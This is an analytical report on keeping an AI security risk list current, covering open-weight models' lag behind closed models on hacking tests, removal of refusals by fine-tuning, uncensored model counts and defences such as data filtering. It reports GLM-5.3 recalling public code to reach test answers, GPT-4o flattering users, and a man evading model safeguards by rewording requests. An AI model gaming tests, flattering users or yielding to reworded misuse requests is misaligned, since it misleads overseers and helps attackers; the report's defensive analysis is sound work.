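*R*/*T* + *D*(*T*/2 + *F*)

The first part falls as editions become rarer, while the second rises. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*D*). Nobody seems to have measured *R* or *D* for a risk list, but the formula shows what ratio of *R* to *D* would justify a given schedule. A 20.5-month interval is best only if *R*, the cost of a revision, is about 210 times *D*. A six-month interval is best if *R* is 18 times *D*. Preferring one schedule to the other therefore implies a large claim about costs.

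Because of the square root, if techniques start to appear four times as fast, *D* becomes four times as large but the best interval only halves. Maintainers should publish editions more often when the field speeds up, but they don't need to increase the frequency in proportion.

Each new edition creates work for people who had no part in drafting it, because they have to update training material, tests and reports. Frequent changes can also confuse people who use the catalogue's labels. By July 2026, MITRE had replaced the poisoned-tool technique it added that February with part of a broader one called "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts". Anyone who had adopted the first label had to change it within about five months.

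Tools can reduce this work. Bergeron (2025) describes software that shows what changed between two versions of ATT&CK and helps users update the links from their own documents. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) provides a machine-readable list of changes. OWASP could publish a similar list for its entries, so that a company's software would flag only the tests that a revision affects.

Frequent revision also increases the risk of false alarms. Hugging Face first attributed its July 2026 breach to an outside attacker, and OpenAI corrected this five days later. A list revised during those five days could have presented the case as a criminal campaign. Researchers also sometimes find that an alarming demonstration works on only one model or stops working after an update. A year between editions gives them time to find this out, but users get no warning in the meantime if the attack is real.

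The harm from a false alarm depends on what readers do with the information. Testing for an attack that never becomes common may waste an afternoon, but a new Top 10 entry for it could displace a more serious risk and remain in procurement forms for two years. This is a good reason to add techniques quickly but change entries slowly.

### Stable entries with frequently updated techniques

ATLAS already works roughly like this. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. The July 2026 catalogue also has 16 tactics, though not exactly the same ones, and more than three times as many techniques and sub-techniques. Most of the growth is below the level of tactics because tactics describe attackers' aims, which change slowly.

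MITRE labels techniques by the strength of the evidence for them, so it can add a technique early without overstating the danger. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident against an AI system. MITRE still labels prompts that drive up computing costs as feasible. Users can filter the catalogue by these labels, so a cautious team can test every technique, while a small team can start with those already used in real incidents.

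OWASP could keep its ten entries fixed for about two years and publish new attack scenarios under them every three months. The last revision kept nine of the ten names, so most new techniques would probably fit an existing entry. If 90% do and wait two months on average, while the other 10% wait 15 months for the next full edition, the overall average wait would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 months, compared with 13.25 months under the latest schedule.

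The real saving would be smaller if nobody wrote the techniques up promptly. OWASP would need a few people whose job was to watch for new research and draft short scenarios from it, instead of asking hundreds of volunteers for a large effort every two years. A smaller document can come out sooner. For example, OWASP's guide to agentic threats covered memory poisoning in February 2025, ten months before the agentic Top 10 did.

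Urgent cases may need a faster response than a quarterly update. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team matched attacks on it to ATLAS techniques and looked for steps that attackers depend on, since blocking one can stop several attacks. A report like this can come out without a vote, and maintainers can decide later whether any of it belongs in the permanent text.

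Updating the scenarios under an unchanged entry can create a problem for auditors, because "tested against LLM01:2026" could mean something different in December than it did in August. ATT&CK uses two-part version numbers, with one part for main releases and the other for small corrections. OWASP could number its scenario updates in a similar way, so that a supplier would have to say which set it tested against. A buyer could then ask for tests of the latest scenarios without waiting for a new Top 10.

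## Measuring how quickly open-weight models catch up

An edition that lasts nearly two years can go out of date even if nobody invents a new technique. An attack that only a few vetted companies could carry out when the list was published may be available to anyone with a rented server a few months later. Developers of closed models can control who uses a dangerous ability, but that control matters little once an open-weight model has the same ability. Maintainers can estimate how long this takes from the capability gap, which is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on a given kind of task.

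The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI gives an open-weight model a set of tasks, finds a leading closed model that scored about the same, and counts the months between the two release dates. Most of the recent measurements concern hacking, so they show how useful a model would be to an attacker, but not how likely the same model is to follow a hidden instruction when used in an email assistant.

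### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of this lag in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (released in April).

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. They ranged from 18 that a technical person with little security knowledge could do to eight that required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

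In the second part, the models attacked simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack chain that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro must have been more than seven months behind the best closed models on the simulated network, since it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. The headline figure is still the right one for judging misuse, because attackers can pick the best model available.

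AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An evaluation from the end of that year by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is consistent with this. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, solved 50.5% of a test built on published vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Opus 4, released that May, solved 66.7%.

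The gap narrowed, but this finding compares only two periods and a handful of models. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also trusts the network results less than the narrow-task results, because it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

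Price is unlikely to deter attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if some runs get past the step where the others fail.

### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind

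DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with closed models that were two months old. On AISI's narrow tasks, the lag was five months. In May 2026, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months, finding that V4 Pro performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

CAISI combined many tests into a single score with a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

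1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

CAISI scores models' ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about an 18% chance under this formula and V4 Pro about 7%.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its set in advance and included some unpublished tests, whose answers couldn't have been in a model's training data. V4 Pro did worst on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. For example, it solved 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, while the two models scored the same on one of the mathematics competitions.

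The measured gap also depends on which subjects are tested. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, whereas AISI looked only at hacking. The evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a six-month-old closed model overall and to a four-month-old one on hacking. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026, but its later figure for hacking is longer.

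CAISI fitted trend lines to American and Chinese models, while AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a trend line smooths out the sudden narrowing of the gap when a new release catches up. Between releases the gap grows by a month every month, so a gap measured on the day of a release tends to be the shortest.

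Results also depend on how much effort testers put in. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each hacking challenge, and AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. AISI made no special attempt to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A criminal group that spends weeks adapting one model to one job might get better results than either institute did.

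### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, four days before that deadline.

The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get from one of these flaws towards full control of the program. The table also draws on The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

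| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading models. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all the steps in any run in April, so by that measure an open-weight developer caught up in three months. However, one success in ten runs is thin evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

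The target determines whether a model's first success or its ability to succeed reliably matters more. An attacker who can try a thousand poorly monitored companies needs only an occasional success, but one who fails against a bank and is noticed may not get a second attempt. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test can't show how Kimi K3 would perform against a closely monitored target like a bank.

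The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain the weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would contain few good examples of hacking. This is speculation, and even if it is right, the effect would offer little lasting protection because a developer can train the skill directly, as Z.ai did within weeks.

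### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had let the model practise these tasks in controlled environments. During the delay, the company gave access only to selected security partners while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

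Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from flaws) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

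By these figures, the gap had closed for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time, completing 66 more tasks when given four more hours, compared with 25 more for GLM-5.3.

Anthropic published its own study of GLM-5.3 on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated misuse, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders.

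Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open ones, but others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Closed models had begun to reach this level about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

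Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect memory of public code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular's researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code, which gave it a clue or confirmed its answer. Closed models do this too, so recall may not change the gap much if it is equally common in both. But it makes any test on well-known public code a poor guide to how a model would handle a company's private software. The same problem may affect CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 came out ahead, because that test uses known flaws.

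The two-week delay gave a few partners a head start, but it was short compared with a gap of several months. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used the weights afterwards.

### Measurements up to December 2026

Later estimates have stayed in roughly the same range. Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Another group of researchers asked ten security professionals how long each task would take a person, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A summary of that work from Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, reposted by 4o4-ai, gives a gap of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

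AISI published its newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on December 8. It concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while downloadable models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that one of these networks had antivirus software running on every machine. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

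| Tester | Open-weight model | Tasks | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Better-defended simulated networks | 4 to release, 5 to published weights |

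The last row shows a small ambiguity in all such figures, which is that a model can be available as a service before its weights are released. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro through its service in October and promised the weights by November 4. For a risk list, the later date counts, because until the weights are out the company can still watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model still equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, about three months after Kimi K3 had fallen well short of the leading models on an easier network. Maintainers who wait for the next major model may therefore miss a large change in an existing one.

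### Three to five gaps between two editions

OWASP's last two editions came out 20.5 months apart, which is about three times as long as a seven-month gap (20.5 / 7 = 2.9) and about five times as long as a four-month gap (20.5 / 4 = 5.1).

The comparison shows that any capability closed models gain in the first 13.5 to 16.5 months after an edition is published will probably be available in downloadable models before the next edition appears. It doesn't show that open-weight models become three to five times as capable. If the gap stays constant, they improve at the same pace as closed models, only later.

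That causes trouble for any likelihood rating fixed at publication. Suppose maintainers rate an attack as unlikely because only closed models can carry it out and their developers control access. After *G* months, an open-weight model can do it too. If the list stays in force for *T* months, the rating rests on a false assumption for this share of its life:

(*T* − *G*) / *T*

With *T* at 20.5 and *G* between 4 and 7, the rating is out of date for 66% to 80% of its life. If the maintainers stopped collecting evidence three months before publication, three months of the gap would already have passed when the list came out. The assumption would then fail one to four months later, and the share would rise to 80% to 95%. Even two editions a year, as OWASP once planned, would only roughly keep up.

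Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in the same month that the 2026 edition of the list came out, and by November people could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Many likelihoods don't depend on the gap. Anyone can type an instruction in white letters into an email, so a better model barely changes the odds of that attack on the email assistant. A better model changes the odds much more for an attack that needs an unknown flaw in the software that opens the assistant's attachments, since finding one used to take a skilled specialist. Maintainers could record the assumption behind each rating that does depend on the gap, such as "low while no open-weight model can get through a defended network". AISI's December result would then have prompted a review of only the ratings that relied on that assumption.

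### Hard exploits, hardware and ordinary crime

The gap on the hardest tasks can differ greatly from the average gap, which was measured on easier ones. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has no deliberately planted route in. If the usual gap holds for this network, an open-weight model will do the same between about April and July 2027. That would be well before the next OWASP edition if the last interval between editions repeats.

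Results against real software are mixed too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit browser flaws in the days between the maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tried. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000. The model also found an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, and Mozilla fixed it.

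Few people could run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. Even at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. A criminal with enough money could still rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model. Faisal puts the cost of K3.1 Pro's successful runs in AISI's test at about $42 each. A hosting company could in principle notice an attack in progress, but none of the providers that Ament and colleagues used stepped in.

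The gap between frontier and open-weight models may hardly matter for everyday crime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary hacking "does not require frontier models anymore". He describes a man of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that he had permission. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests. Treating the gap as preparation time assumes that access controls work until open-weight models catch up, but in this case they did very little. A list's maintainers would do better to treat such attacks as already available to everyone and consider the gap only for abilities that are scarce.

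Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, sometimes more than from closed ones. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach after leading American models declined to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview in the months when few others had a comparable model.

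However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained incident responders, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system is working. Ament and colleagues do not claim that either attackers or defenders gain more overall. Their Firefox attacks each took less than two days, while Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly.

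## What removable safeguards and permanent copies change

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Much of the standard advice on securing language models assumes that the provider stays in control after release and can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts, fix faults and, if necessary, withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these measures works reliably once the weights are public.

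### Five powers a developer gives up

A developer can publish filters alongside its weights, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done, but it can't make anyone use them. It can monitor use and ban accounts only on its own service, not on downloaded copies. The developer may be able to sue someone who breaks its licence, but it would first have to identify them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to compare patching and withdrawal for closed and open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model used in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer that stops distributing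 a model makes it harder to get, but existing copies keep working.

Permanent copies also help security teams. A firm that has tested a downloaded model can keep using that exact version, whereas the provider of a closed model may change it and make the test results out of date.

Even when a developer has lost control of a model, a hosting company may still have some. Many people use the largest open-weight models through such companies, which can filter requests, log use and ban customers much as the original developer could. But a banned customer can move to another host, and hosts don't always step in, as Ament and colleagues found with their browser attacks. Anyone judging a risk therefore needs to know who runs the model as well as whether its weights are public.

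### The test of 21 open-weight models

People can remove a model's trained refusals by training it further or editing its weights directly. Both are far cheaper than building a model, because refusal training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues say enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The team tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and method, since a safeguard can look strong only because the attacker chose bad settings. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

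The researchers counted a modified model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded models that agree to everything but are too damaged to be useful. When the researchers dropped the rule and looked only for harmful answers, one model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. The score also reflects the quality of the answers, so 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of requests succeeded. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before modification and 0.90 afterwards.

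None of the 21 models in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* had more than 8 billion parameters, about 1/350th the size of Kimi K3, so describing them as among the most popular open-weight models makes them sound more powerful than they were. Five were versions of a single Llama model with different defences added. In preliminary tests, two larger models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters did no better than smaller models from the same families. The evidence for the newest models is more limited but consistent with this. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

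People can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues trained models on harmless material, as a law firm might do to teach a model its drafting style, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. For one Llama model, the average score was 0.35 after harmless training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore test its refusals again, even if the original developer tested them thoroughly.

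### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that included models with and without their refusals. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse in the organisation's catalogue. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. Some versions stated a harmful aim, some gave no aim and some claimed to come from a researcher.

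The models refused outright 57% of the time. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. In 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%, so an attacker often didn't need to modify anything.

Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving these two out would improve the poor overall result only slightly, lowering the figure from about 33% to 28%, if every model answered the same number of prompts and every compliant answer gave real help.

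Publishing the weights made less difference to safety than one might expect among models with their safeguards in place. The safest in the pilot were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi. That ranking is useful to a company choosing a model that its staff or customers will use as supplied, but much less useful for predicting what criminals will do with Falcon3, since they can modify it first.

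### Counting unrestricted models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), the AI security company 10a Labs tried to measure how many modified models are in circulation. It searched Hugging Face for typical keywords in several languages and went through everything that known prolific uploaders had published between January 2024 and early March 2026. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant. The company also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications that use or recommend such models.

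| What 10a Labs counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Original unrestricted models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of unrestricted models | 8,164 |
| Blends with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Applications that use or recommend unrestricted models | 1,643 |
| Applications classified as explicitly malicious | 411 |

A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

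These numbers are rough because GPT-5 classified everything once, no human checked a sample, and 10a Labs didn't measure the error rate. The application count is especially sensitive to mistakes because the company started with 44,705 GitHub candidates. If the classification wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant ones, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be errors.

An application's purpose also doesn't show how many people use it, or whether anyone has committed a crime with it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Users star a project to bookmark it, so most of these projects had attracted little interest.

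The growth in modified models is easier to establish than their exact number. Producers published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

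### Why takedowns leave copies behind

Other people had repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times (8,164 / 3,471). The number varied widely, and one producer's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 copies. Only 24% of producers also redistributed models, so the person who made a model usually has no control over the copies. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain in other accounts and formats, and sometimes on other sites.

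Redistribution is more concentrated than production. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, but deleting everything from all three would still have left about 3,960 copies on Hugging Face alone. One of the three accounts disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data. The company says the account's 936 models still exist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many remain.

Users sometimes organise to save models before a ban takes effect. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban in May 2025, its users downloaded the affected models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The advance notice was meant to be fair to the people who had made the models, but it also gave others time to copy them.

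Takedowns may still reduce casual misuse. New applications for unrestricted models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up before the surge in new models, while existing ones were becoming easier to install. That suggests many developers use whatever is convenient, so a host could deter some of them by making these models harder to find, though this would not stop anyone who already has the file.

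### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without the documents that a keyword search, in some cases followed by a small classifier, had linked to dangerous biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the strictest version removed 8–9% of the documents.

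The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also stayed poor at answering questions about dangerous biology through up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

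OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. A model can still learn a lot from half a dataset, which may explain part of the difference from O'Brien's results. Casper and colleagues conclude that success probably depends on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish.

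Both projects concentrated on biology, which is the more serious problem for a security risk list. A model trained without information about software flaws can't help attackers exploit them or defenders find them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Filtering can't do much about fraud, since a convincing email about a late delivery requires no dangerous knowledge.

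### Training models to resist modification

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals hard to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had protected in this way. The best version lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its general-knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

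The team then rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a weakened attack. One cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. One of the protected Llama models also lost fewer refusals during harmless training, so these methods may be worth using against accidental loss of refusals even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

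A defence can also fail because its designers prepared for the wrong attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simpler, well-known methods raised attackers' success rates against safeguards meant to withstand retraining from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*.

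Researchers usually measure a defence's resistance in training steps, which can make it sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A better measure for a risk list would be the total money and time an attacker needs, including the time spent finding suitable data and settings.

### Releasing a model in stages

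A developer can offer a model through its own service or to a few partners before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The developer keeps all five powers until it publishes the weights, but a short trial with selected partners may not attract the people most likely to misuse the model.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to publish only part of a model. The user's computer could run some of it while the developer's server runs the rest, which would keep the developer involved in every reply. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and constant traffic between the two computers slows the model down. Developers could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Neither arrangement gives users a complete model they can run independently, so both can only be steps toward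 an open-weight release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing a model, developers can at least find out what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should include how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore attacked its own model before releasing it in August 2025.

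Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first trained away nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe requests while preserving its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time.

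In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete the simulated network exercises without hints. Removing the refusals didn't improve its hacking because the original model had never refused those tasks. It mostly failed for reasons such as managing its time badly or stopping too early.

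OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified version of gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. They also noted that other open-weight models already matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported releasing gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with other open-weight models can still lead to a very dangerous model, if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also object that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework without outside oversight, and note that hundreds of versions without refusals appeared afterwards.

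The result is also limited to the tools of 2025. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model and small training sets, and they acknowledge that better software and training sets might have improved the model's performance. Anyone can now combine the same weights with newer tools, so a developer would need to repeat the test from time to time to know whether the result still holds.

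Few developers have published even one test of hostile modification. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only the gpt-oss report described tests of hostile modification. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The developers may have done more than they reported, but a buyer cannot tell.

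### Hugging Face's content policy

Sites that host models could refuse to carry dangerous ones. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's policy as restricting content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also covers content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can act case by case on material outside the listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this sets out no criteria.

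The word "designed" makes the rule's scope unclear, because someone who removes a model's refusals has made it more useful to hackers without necessarily designing it for them. A strict reading would cover very few models, mainly those whose makers advertise them for attacks, while a broad reading could cover almost any model that writes code, including many with their safeguards intact.

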